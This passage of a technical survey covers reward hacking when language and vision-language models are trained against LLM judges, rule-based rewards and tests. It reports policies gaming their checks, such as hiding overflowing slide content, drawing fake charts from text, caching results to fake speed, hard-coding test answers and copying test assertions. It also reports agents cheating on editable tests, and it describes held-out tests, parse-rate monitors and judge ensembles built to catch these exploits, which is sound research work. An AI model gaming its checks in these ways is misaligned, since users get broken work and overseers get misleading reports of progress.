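With the agent and judge alone, the games worked better, but their aesthetics score fell by about 10 points. Website accuracy rose in the same run, so a developer who tested only on ordinary websites would have missed the decline. Models other than the training judge graded both benchmarks, which makes the fall in aesthetics more credible.

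The reference pages reversed this drop but cut the gain in functionality from 4.4 points to 2.1. Using the starting model's own pages worked about as well at first, though several scores got worse later in training. The last row adds a method that gives more credit to the code that ran during successful actions. It raised both game scores by about 5 points.

Visual Anchor can also miss flaws, because it compares only the best screenshot from each page. A policy could in principle score well with one well-drawn screen and neglect the others.

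Wang and colleagues also compared several judges with human ratings of more than 70 pages, written by seven or eight models for ten prompts. The raters used each page without knowing which model had written it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read only the source code, its scores had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.065). When it also had screenshots and a rubric, the correlation was 0.309. The agent-based judge reached 0.812 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

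Training on that judge without reference pages still produced worse-looking games. So high agreement with people on pages from many different models doesn't make a judge safe to train on. GRPO compares several attempts by one policy, which may not differ in the obvious ways that pages from strong and weak models do.

Training with a less accurate judge produced a worse policy, mainly in aesthetics. When Qwen3.6-27B was both the agent and the judge, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.613 with human ratings. The policy trained with this judge scored 62.4 for game functionality, almost as high as the full system, but 75.4 for aesthetics, below the starting model.

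### Pages that did not render

ReLook's judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the request, the code and three screenshots taken over about two seconds. Comments in the code could therefore still affect its score. Li and colleagues set the reward to zero if any screenshot is invalid, to stop the judge from rewarding plausible code that doesn't display properly. This rule is stricter than CodeScaler's syntax gate, because a page can parse correctly and still fail to render.

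They tested the components on 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench, a benchmark of visual and interactive programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, scored the results from 0 to 100.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.59 |
| Judge's score | 24.89 |
| Judge's score, with zero for failed renders | 25.84 |
| The same, accepting only revisions that score higher | 27.88 |

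The ReLook paper says that its zero-reward rule prevents reward hacking, but the 0.95-point gain from the rule doesn't measure how often hacking occurred. The benchmark also gives zero to pages that don't render, so the score would rise if the policy simply produced more valid pages. The share of valid pages rose from about 40% to about 80% during training, which the paper attributes partly to instructions in the prompt.

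On FullStack-Bench-Html, a set of front-end tasks with unit tests, the pass rate of the policy trained on the judge's score alone fell from 65.00% to 63.25%, even though Gemini's score for its pages had risen. The same training raised the pass rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 57.50% to 61.75%. A small fall in one of two models is weak evidence of exploitation, but a developer should investigate this kind of disagreement between the judge and the tests.

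ReLook also trains the policy to ask the judge for feedback and revise its page. Some revisions were worse than the original, so the researchers first tried penalizing any revision that lowered the score. The policy avoided the penalty by revising less often, so users would have got first drafts that feedback could have improved.

The researchers replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version. The system samples up to ten attempts to find one. They describe the accepted revisions as steadily improving, but the rule guarantees only that the judge's score rises. Keeping the first attempt that beats the previous best also favours attempts that the judge overrates, much as best-of-n sampling does.

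Five people blindly compared pages from ReLook and its starting model on 100 tasks. They preferred ReLook's page on 50% of the tasks, preferred the starting model's on 20%, and saw no difference on 30%. This would be good evidence of a real gain, but elsewhere the paper says the researchers ran no additional human studies, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result.

### Replacing the judge with rules

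Some visual faults are easy to define precisely enough for a program to measure. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for four faults in slides: the wrong aspect ratio, too much empty space, colliding elements and an unbalanced layout. They trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, to write slides in HTML with these rules as the reward, and the model exploited the rules too.

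The aspect-ratio rule renders a slide in a window 1,280 pixels wide and measures the height of the content. A standard 16:9 slide would be 720 pixels tall. If the content needs 900 pixels, the ratio is 1.42, and the policy should shorten or rearrange the text. Instead, it began using settings such as `min-height` and `overflow: hidden`, which can hold a slide at a fixed height and hide whatever doesn't fit. The slide then had the correct measured ratio, but the user might not see all of its content.

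The rule for empty space measures how much the brightness varies around each point. It counts an area as empty if the standard deviation is below 2.5 levels, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. The policy added textured backgrounds and background images, which the rule counted as content even though the slides were just as empty for the user.

Pan and colleagues found that explicit penalties made the policy abandon whole types of layout, so they changed the measurements instead. They removed the height and overflow settings before measuring the aspect ratio. Before measuring empty space, they removed background images and blurred the slide slightly to smooth out textures. They could make these repairs because they could see which calculation the policy had exploited, which a VLM's score doesn't show.

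They also compared the rules with VLMs on about 2,000 slides that people had labelled for faults. The figures below are ROC-AUC values, the probability that a method ranks a faulty slide as worse than a sound one, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Fault | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aspect ratio | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Too much empty space | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Colliding elements | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
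| Unbalanced layout | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

GPT-5.2 did little better than guessing at judging the slides' aspect ratio. It accepted nearly every slide, including some that were almost square, even though its prompt said slides had to be 16:9. Asking it to reason first or to give yes-or-no answers didn't help. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so newer models may do better, but a developer can have a program measure the width and height instead.

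The researchers then trained the same model with GPT-5-mini's score for the rendered slide as the reward. The table compares the results, with quality scores out of 5.

| Training reward | Correct aspect ratio (within 5%) | GPT-5-mini score | GPT-5.2 score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 4.654 | 3.988 | 3.314 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45% | 4.754 | 4.033 | 3.354 |
| Rules | 75% | 4.729 | 4.042 | 3.435 |
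| Rules, each normalised separately | 85% | 4.771 | 4.058 | 3.561 |

Pan and colleagues see signs of reward hacking in the second and third rows. GPT-5-mini gives higher scores to the slides from the policy trained on its judgments, while GPT-5.2 and the human raters give higher scores to those from the policy trained on rules. But GPT-5-mini's two scores differ by only 0.025 points, and it gives its highest score to the final version, which never trained on its judgments. The stronger finding is that training on GPT-5-mini's judgments raised its score by 0.10 and the human score by only 0.04, while the final version raised the human score by 0.25.

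The VLM, GPT-5-mini, also gave all eight slides the same score in about 30% of groups, so GRPO had nothing to learn from in those groups. With the final version of the rules, this happened in only 0.14% of groups.

Removing the KL penalty improved the slides' scores on the rules but made the policy collapse into a few conservative templates. Without the penalty, 95% of slides had the right aspect ratio, and empty space, collisions and imbalance all fell well below their levels in the normal run. GPT-5-mini's average score fell only from 4.77 to 4.72, because it graded each slide separately and its score did not cover variety. The repetition is visible when someone looks at many slides together.

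### Dividing the work between rules and judges

*CogEvol* combines rules and a VLM judge in its reward for slides. The rules supply 40% of the reward and cover properties such as collisions, use of space and chart geometry. The VLM supplies the other 60% by rating how faithfully the rendered slide presents the requested content.

The policy also got around the chart rules by building fake charts out of styled text. The judge received an image with something like a chart in it, but the user got text with no real chart element. The developers added a penalty for this, and went through five versions of the rules as the policy found new exploits.

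The rules also limited the effect of the judge's preferences. While a bug weakened the rules, the fidelity score rose by 0.46 points out of 5, but the layout score fell by as much as 0.31, and the share of slides with severely broken layouts reached 45%. After the developers fixed the bug, both scores could improve together.

The four projects differ in how much they left to a VLM and in how they checked the results:

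| Project | Rules and measurements in the reward | VLM's part in the reward | Checks outside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CogEvol*, interactive pages | Whether controls respond | Appearance and content | Manual tests of 24 and 30 pages |
| Wang and colleagues | None, apart from running the page | Interaction, appearance and comparison with a reference | Benchmarks with other judges |
| Li and colleagues | Rendering and length | Overall quality | Gemini 2.5 Pro, unit tests and a reported human comparison |
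| Pan and colleagues | Four layout faults and rendering | None | Two VLMs and human ratings |

Pan and colleagues have the strongest evidence that people preferred the trained model's output. Their raters scored anonymous slides in random order, and the improvement over the starting model was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues used human ratings to validate their judge but relied on other models to measure the gain from training.

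Mistakes in the evaluation software can also inflate a model's measured gain. In one of *CogEvol*'s early evaluations, a bug sent the model a general template without the user's topic. The model appeared to gain 11.6 points over two training runs because it had become better at polishing the template. With the topics restored, the gain was 4.8 points.

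## Checking judge gains with held-out tests and syntax checks

Web pages and slides are hard to test automatically, so the projects that trained on them relied mostly on other models and small groups of people to check their gains. When a policy writes functions or whole programs, a developer can run them. The basic check is to score the same programs with both the judge and tests not used in training, and see whether the two scores change together.

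### Running the comparison

1. Before training, set aside problems that the policy will never train on, with tests that appear in no prompt and no reward.
2. Run a known correct solution and a few deliberately broken ones against each problem's tests. The correct one should pass and the others should fail.
3. Have the starting model and every saved checkpoint write the same number of programs for each problem, with the same prompt and sampling settings.
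4. Give each program to the judge, check that it parses, and run it. Keep all three results for every program.
5. Plot the judge's score, the share of programs that parse and the share that pass against the training step.
6. Compare the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the pass rate with the same gap for the starting model.

The judge and the tests have to score the same programs because two batches from one checkpoint differ by chance. The starting model matters in the last step because some gap is normal. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, found that most runs scored at least slightly worse on held-out data than on public data. Runs that an LLM judge had labelled as reward hacking had larger gaps. But the judge had access to the held-out scores, so the paper treats this result as a coherence check, not independent validation.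 A developer who wants two independent measurements has to keep the test results out of the judge's prompt.

Held-out tests also need to differ from the tests used in training without adding new requirements. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, offers a useful way to do this. For a database, the tests visible to the agent check selecting, joining and grouping separately, while the held-out tests combine them in a single query. The specification already requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

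Nearly all the tested agents passed almost every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line hash table of memorised test inputs. More search steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and in several settings widened it.

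The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The name is too strong, because an agent that makes an honest mistake while connecting two features produces the same gap. Similarly, a gap between a judge's scores and test results shows that the judge overstates how well the programs work, but the developer has to read some of the programs to find out why.

### How large a change has to be

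Suppose a developer tests the starting model and the trained model on 500 problems, with one program each per problem. After training, 35 problems that used to pass now fail, and 25 that used to fail now pass. The other 440 are unchanged. The change in correctness is

(25 − 35) / 500 = −0.02, or −2 points

Its standard error depends on how many problems changed in either direction:

√((60/500 − 0.02²) / 500) ≈ 0.0155

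The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or about −5 to +1 points. This comparison is paired because it uses the change on each problem. If the pass rates were 50% and 48% and the developer treated the two sets of results as independent, the interval would be about −8 to +4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired comparison wherever possible. It also gives a correction for groups of related problems, such as issues from the same repository, which tend to pass or fail together.

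Suppose the judge's acceptance rate rose by 10 points on the same programs. The tests make a gain in correctness of more than about 1 point implausible, so additional correct programs can't explain most of the rise. The developer can't conclude that training made the programs worse, because the interval includes zero. These two numbers don't establish proxy exploitation either, because the judge may also reward readability or may have started to accept correct programs it used to reject.

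Splitting the judge's verdicts by test result helps to separate these cases. The following made-up counts fit the example:

| Programs the judge accepted | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 of 250 | 200 of 240 |
| Wrong | 50 of 250 | 100 of 260 |
| All | 250 of 500 | 300 of 500 |

Here the judge accepts 50 more programs, and the number of wrong programs it accepts has also risen by 50. The developer can then look for features that have become more common in the accepted wrong programs, and add or remove them to see whether the verdict changes. The developer can also check how many tests the wrong programs pass, because a judge might reasonably give a higher score to a program that fails only one edge case.

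Five hundred problems are too few to detect small changes. If 12% of problems change their result, as they do here, an interval of ±2 points requires about 1,150 problems. Taking more samples per problem can also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test set. Averaging over several answers per question reduces only prediction noise.

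Prediction noise is usually the larger of the two when similar models are compared. Wang shows this by testing two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per problem, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence that one was better. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence.

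A smooth training curve can still mislead, because every checkpoint is tested on the same problems. The curve's fluctuations reflect prediction noise but not data noise, which comes from the choice of problems, so a developer should calculate the confidence interval from the results on individual problems instead of estimating it from the curve. If the developer uses the held-out tests to choose the best checkpoint, that checkpoint's score will be slightly too high. Testing it on a second set of problems, used only once at the end, avoids this.

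### A high judge score for code that could not run

In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) ran a judge, a parser and tests on the same programs, and the three gave very different results. The study repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: the base model, one trained with GRPO on test results, and one trained with GRPO on the verdicts of a strong LLM judge. Each version answered 421 Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP.

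In the original evaluation, the base, test-trained and judge-trained models each wrote 32 answers per problem, and about 0.4% of the answers from all three were empty or had invalid syntax. Fetanat then downloaded the released checkpoints and generated 128 new answers per problem on different hardware. The base model's rate of invalid answers stayed at 0.4%, but the rate rose to 63.0% for the test-trained model and 66.9% for the judge-trained model.

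Almost all of these failures came from closing brackets that matched no opening bracket, as in this line:

```python
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

The surrounding code usually looked plausible. Answers cut off for length would tend to leave brackets open, but only one of the judge-trained model's 36,051 invalid answers had that pattern. Extracting the code differently also made no real difference.

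The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, read each problem, a reference solution and the model's answer, and replied with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The table shows the results for the new answers, in percent.

| Check | Base model | Test-trained | Judge-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that parse | 99.60 | 36.96 | 33.10 |
| Judge, pass@1 | 84.12 | 67.45 | 68.10 |
| Judge, pass@128 | 97.15 | 95.25 | 96.44 |
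| Judge and parser, pass@1 | 83.92 | 30.05 | 27.59 |
| Judge and parser, pass@128 | 97.15 | 66.27 | 66.51 |
| Tests, pass@1 | 33.74 | 12.39 | 11.42 |
| Tests, pass@128 | 44.18 | 30.17 | 28.27 |

With 128 attempts per problem, the judge accepted at least one answer on 409 problems for the base model and 406 for the judge-trained model, even though most of the judge-trained model's answers could not run. At least one answer passed the tests on 186 problems for the base model and 119 for the judge-trained model.

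The judge approved 61% of the judge-trained model's answers that failed to parse, compared with 83% of those that parsed. So syntax errors made approval less likely, but more than half of the answers it approved from this model still could not run.

A smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, detected more of the damage. Given the same prompt, it approved only 30% of the judge-trained model's unparseable answers. Under its scoring, the model's pass@32 was about 16 points lower than in the original evaluation, compared with a drop of less than 3 points under the larger judge. Both judges come from one model family, so the comparison is weak evidence about other judges, but it is another reason not to assume that a larger judge is safer.

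None of this shows proxy exploitation. The test-trained model was damaged in almost the same way, although no judge had rewarded it. The judge's score fell slightly between the two evaluations, whereas exploitation would have raised it during training. The original answers parsed almost every time, which suggests that something went wrong after training, such as a corrupted file or a change in how the software loaded the model or formatted the prompts. But Fetanat found no checksums for the original model files and only partial records of the settings, so the cause remains unknown. Both damaged models came through the same release process, so they are better counted as one incident than two.

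### Why pass@k hid the damage

With n answers to a problem, of which c succeed, the usual estimate of pass@k is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. When k equals n, as with 128 attempts here, the estimate is 1 if any answer succeeds and 0 otherwise. It makes no difference whether the judge approved one answer or all 128.

This makes the measure very sensitive to wrong approvals by the judge. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of approving each bad answer, the chance that it would approve at least one of 128 would be 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%. On 105 of the 421 problems, every answer from the judge-trained model had invalid syntax. The tests could never count those problems as solved, but the judge would if it approved any one of the 128 answers.

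The difference is clearer with fewer attempts. The judge's gap between the base model and the judge-trained model was 16.0 points at pass@1, 2.1 at pass@32 and 0.7 at pass@128, where the 95% interval (−1.2 to 2.6) includes zero. With tests, the gap was 22.3 points at pass@1 and still 15.9 at pass@128. Even pass@1 understated the damage under the judge, because the share of answers that parsed fell by 66.5 points.

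To see how the judge responds to a known amount of damage, Fetanat took 13,472 of the base model's answers, added one extra bracket to a chosen share of them, and had the judge score them again. With the extra bracket in about 60% of the answers, the share that parsed fell from 99.5% to 39.9%. The judge's pass@1 fell from 84.0% to 69.2%, but its pass@32 barely changed, from 96.2% to 96.0%. When Fetanat broke every answer, the judge's pass@32 was still 91.9%.

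The same experiment shows that pass@k can also hide damage when answers are scored with tests. With 60% of the answers broken, pass@32 under the tests fell only from 42.8% to 41.1%. The brackets were spread at random, so most problems still had several intact answers among their 32. In the real incident, the errors were concentrated, some problems lost every answer, and the drop under the tests was much larger. A developer should therefore report pass@1 for both the judge and the tests, even when the headline figure uses a larger k.

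### Using the parse rate as a monitor

A parser takes very little compute and needs no tests, so a developer can run it on every program in a training run, including those for problems without tests. In the replayed evaluation, an alarm with a threshold anywhere between 1% and 50% invalid answers would have distinguished the base model from the damaged ones. Fetanat recommends reporting the parse rate beside every judge-based score, but has not tested how often harmless changes to the set-up would trigger such an alarm.

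This monitor is still useful alongside a gate like CodeScaler's, which gives unparseable code no reward, because the gate acts during training and a fault in a saved file or a prompt template can appear later. The monitor should measure the parse rate before any filtering, because a developer who discards invalid programs first will always see 100%.

Parsing is weak evidence that code is correct. When Fetanat counted only answers that the judge approved and the parser accepted, the judge-trained model's pass@128 was 66.5%, still more than twice the 28.3% it scored on the tests. Python's parser also accepts empty files and files containing only comments. The monitor has to count these as failures, or a policy that learned to write empty programs, as Yao and colleagues' did, would have a perfect parse rate.

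If the rate falls, the developer needs enough information to trace the cause. Fetanat recommends saving every program from each evaluation, along with the judge's input and decision, the sampling settings, the tokenizer version and a checksum for each checkpoint.

### Testing the tests

Execution results can also be wrong, as some were in the replayed evaluation. The MBPP prompts described a function without naming it, but the tests called it by a particular name, so correct functions with other names failed. The base model's pass@128 on the 257 MBPP problems was 12.45%. It rose to 79.38% when Fetanat added the expected names to the prompts and generated new answers.

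The gap between the base model's scores under the judge and under the tests was probably due more to unfair tests than to a lenient judge. Its pass@128 was 53 points higher under the judge. If it had solved the HumanEval problems as before and the MBPP problems at the higher rate, its test score would have been about 85%, leaving a gap of about 12 points. The comparison between the base and damaged models is safer, because all three faced the same prompts and tests.

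Fetanat also had to discard results from an earlier scorer that could define a HumanEval test function without calling it, which let wrong programs pass. The replacement scorer counts a program as correct only if a success signal appears after the tests finish. It accepted all 421 reference solutions and rejected programs that returned nothing, exited early or tried to forge the signal. Checks like these take little time and should be done before comparing models.

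Prompts can also reveal too much, which is the opposite of the naming problem. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B on about 4,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests. The prompts included the test assertions, as is usual for MBPP. The policy learned to copy these tests into its code, and its pass@1 on 500 MBPP test problems reached 92.0%. Only 1.8% of the answers both passed the tests and were found sound by an LLM judge that looked for errors in the reasoning.

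The policy had not trained on those 500 problems, but the prompts contained the tests, so only the problems were held out. A developer who had held out only the problems would have reported an excellent result. A version that also had to stay close to a larger teacher model passed only 45.6% of the time, but 34.2% of its answers both passed and were sound.

The 1.8% figure depends on the accuracy of the LLM judge. A human auditor who did not know which method had produced each answer agreed with all 60 sampled verdicts, but these covered only mathematics problems. For a coding task, running the same programs on new inputs would be a more direct check. The two MBPP problems suggest that prompts should give the function's name and arguments but hide the assertions.

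Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways to get a good result from weak tests in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*. They trained models to write fast programs, and measured speed by running each program several times and averaging the results. The policy added a cache that stored the answer from the first run, so later runs had almost nothing to compute:

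```python
@lru_cache(maxsize=None)
def isPalindrome(self, s):
```

The function was no faster on its first call. Starting a new process for each run would remove its advantage on later calls, because nothing would remain in memory.

In the other case, the task was to compute Fibonacci numbers, and the tests covered only a few small inputs. The policy wrote out a table of the answers up to the 30th number and looked them up. An input of 31 would have caused an error, but the program passed the tests and got a high score for speed. Feng and colleagues give these as examples and do not report how often they occurred. Neither exploit needs a learned judge, but both could make a judge-trained policy look better on a held-out check with the same weaknesses.

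### When the judge is the better check

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EVILGENIE* that an LLM judge was highly effective at detecting cheating by coding agents in clear cases, and that held-out tests added very little. This seems to contradict the advice to rely on held-out tests. They gave the agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. Before the agent started, they removed 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They then compared two ways of detecting cheating, which were running the removed tests and asking the judge, which saw the problem and the final program but not the tests.

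Fourteen submissions from Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven had cheated, and three used a rule of thumb that worked for many inputs but didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Comparing visible and held-out results also failed to identify some submissions. Three of Claude Code's rules of thumb passed every test in both sets, and some agents hard-coded a few answers but still failed the visible tests.

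The researchers then compared several LLM judges on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On problems with clear and consistent tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known mistakes. But the full set had only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, too few to rank the better judges. The researchers also hand-reviewed mainly the submissions that at least one method had flagged, so they would probably have missed any cheating that no method flagged.

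The judge did well here because it was an independent measurement. The agents were trying to pass the tests and had not been rewarded for satisfying the judge. Hard-coded answers are also easy to recognise in the code. In judge-based training, the held-out tests are the independent measurement, because the policy learns throughout the run what the judge accepts and the tests have no influence on it. Gabor and colleagues' results therefore give no reason to trust a judge's scores for a policy that was trained on them.

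The held-out tests also did poorly partly because of how the researchers chose them. A random 30% of a test suite misses the same errors as the other 70%, so a heuristic that passes one part will often pass the other. Tests that combine features, like those in SpecBench, or that use much larger inputs are more likely to expose such a heuristic. Even so, Gabor and colleagues point out that on the unambiguous problems, every incorrect program that had clearly cheated failed at least one held-out test. They suggest using these tests as a first filter that takes little compute, so that a more compute-intensive judge has fewer programs to evaluate.

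### Qualities that tests do not measure

Tests can't show whether a program is readable, whether its design will make later changes easy, or whether an explanation helps the person who asked for it. If a judge rewards these qualities, its score can rise while the pass rate stays the same, and the test results won't show whether the programs improved in these ways. To check, people can compare the programs without knowing which model wrote each one.

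A blind comparison of readability could use only problems where the starting and trained models' programs both pass the held-out tests, so that differences in correctness don't decide the result. Zimmer and colleagues used the same restriction when they had an LLM judge compare the reasoning in pairs of answers. Each reviewer sees the two programs in random order, without model names, and chooses the one that is easier to understand or calls it a tie. This restriction leaves out the harder problems, so the result applies only to tasks that both models can solve.

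The statistics are the same as for tests. Suppose reviewers compare 200 pairs of programs and prefer the trained model's in 90, the starting model's in 60, and neither in 50. The trained model leads by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 27. That is enough to show that reviewers prefer the trained model's code, but not to measure precisely by how much. Several verdicts on the same pair don't count as separate pairs, because they share whatever is unusual about those two programs.

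Reviewers can share the judge's preferences even when they don't know which model wrote the code. If both rate long docstrings highly, a policy that adds them will win the comparison whether or not the code is easier to work with. Wen and colleagues' evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written each program, and they still accepted more wrong programs after training. A developer can measure this shared preference by including some pairs that differ only in the suspected feature, such as the same program with and without a repetitive docstring. If reviewers regularly choose the longer version, their preference for the trained model doesn't show whether its code has improved.

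The developer can get more direct evidence of clarity by asking reviewers to fix a planted bug or add a small feature than by asking them which program looks clearer. The developer then records how long each reviewer takes and whether the result passes its tests. Each reviewer should see only one version of a given program, since working on the first would make the second easier. These tasks take far more time than choosing between two programs, so they suit a final comparison between two models better than a check on every checkpoint.

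## Using several judges to reward and to check

Held-out tests need code that runs, and blind reviews take a lot of people's time, so developers often turn to more judges. They can combine several judges' scores into the training reward, which makes the reward harder to exploit if the judges make different mistakes. They can also train on one judge and use others only to check the results, where growing disagreement between the training judge and the others suggests a false gain. The same judge can't be used for both training and checking in one run, because the policy learns to raise any score included in the reward.

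### Combining scores into one reward

Suppose k judges give a program the scores s₁ to sₖ. The usual ways to turn them into a single reward R are:

- **Mean:** R = m = (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k
- **Minimum:** R = the lowest of s₁, …, sₖ
- **Mean minus a variance penalty:** R = m − λv, where v is the average squared distance of the scores from m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty

The table applies each formula to three made-up programs, with five judges and λ = 0.5.

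| Program | Scores | Mean | Minimum | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 10 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 9, 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

If the judge that gave B a 10 was responding to a confident comment, the mean wrongly ranks B above A. The other two formulas avoid this error, but they can underrate a good program. If C's four high scores are right, C is the best program, but only the mean ranks it first.

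The mean uses every judge's score and works well when errors are small and independent. The minimum requires no tuning, and one judge that doesn't overrate a program is enough to keep its reward down, but one harsh or broken judge can also determine the reward by itself. The variance penalty is a compromise that requires choosing λ. Because variance is in squared points, doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty.

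The minimum and the penalty also require the judges to use the same scale. If one judge scores everything three points lower than the others, the minimum is nearly always that judge's score, and the others have little effect. Reward models can easily differ in this way, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a task doesn't change the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. The mean doesn't have this problem, because GRPO cancels such constants.

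None of the formulas corrects a bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives a long docstring one extra point, the mean and the minimum both rise by one point, and the variance stays the same.

### The effect of shared errors

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The average of k errors then has variance

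(1/k²) × (kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

The table gives this as a percentage of one judge's error variance.

| Correlation r | 3 judges | 5 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 44% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 68% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 92% | 90% |

At r = 0.6, five judges leave 68% of the variance, and no number of judges can bring it below 60%.

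In the earlier model of the judge's score, J = Q + B, quality and error had equal spreads. With one judge, half of the gain in score from best-of-100 selection came from higher quality, which rose by about 1.8 points. Averaging five judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.6 increases that share to 60% and raises quality by 1.9 points. If the five judges' errors were independent, the share would be 83% and quality would rise by 2.3 points.

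The 0.6 is only an illustration. To estimate r for real judges, a developer can have them score programs whose test results are known, then correlate their scores separately for correct and incorrect programs. Pooling the two groups would overstate r, because accurate judges' scores all rise with true quality. The estimate may also become invalid during training, when the policy starts to write programs unlike those in the sample.

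### What happened when ensembles supplied the reward

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the three formulas in a set-up like Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of people, labelled pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers trained five smaller proxies on these labels, and in most experiments each proxy had 44 million parameters. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. The researchers then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with best-of-n, up to n = 12,500, or with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO adapts). In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

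With best-of-n, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. All three formulas ended up scoring higher on the gold model than the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence.

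PPO was harder to control. The minimum and the penalty reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of weight 0.01. Preventing it with a single proxy required a KL weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed. With noisy labels and the mean as the reward, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO, but with the variance penalty it grew by only about 20%. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean had found outputs that some of the proxies overrated. A developer who trains on a mean can log this variance from the scores already computed for the reward. Four proxies did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little.

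The wrong labels in this design were random, which favoured ensembles because the errors didn't push the proxies towards any particular feature. Labels from people or an LLM judge can give every member of an ensemble the same preference, such as one for long answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and got less encouraging results. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. They grouped these into five-member finetune ensembles, whose members share one pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning, and five-member pretrain ensembles, whose members each start from a different pretrained model.

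The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. For summaries, at the largest model size, they averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing among a policy's outputs. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time.

The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy. The summaries were selected by best-of-n, using the largest of the reward models trained for selection.

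| Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% |

Pretrain ensembles did better because their members shared fewer mistakes. When one reward model selected an output, models that shared its pretraining tended to overrate that output too, while models with different pretraining scored it much lower. Separate pretraining therefore lowers r in the formula, though the paper doesn't report r.

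Neither kind of ensemble removed exploitation. In the assistant training data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning on a pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long, but a policy trained for factual consistency learned to write shorter ones with fewer numbers. Policies trained on individual members of the ensemble changed in similar ways, so the members did not disagree enough for averaging to help. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well on outputs similar to those their members learned to tell apart, but that all the members can make the same error on outputs far from their training data.

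The two studies also disagree about which formula for combining the judges' scores works best. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall and that the mean was usually the best or close to it. More cautious formulas did slightly better only when smaller reward models scored summaries. Coste and colleagues used even smaller proxy reward models, often trained on noisy labels, so caution may help mainly when the individual judges are unreliable.

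Later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found that it reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other methods, such as averaging the weights of several reward models or adding small trainable modules to a shared one. These methods use less compute, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members sharing a pretrained model make the most similar errors.

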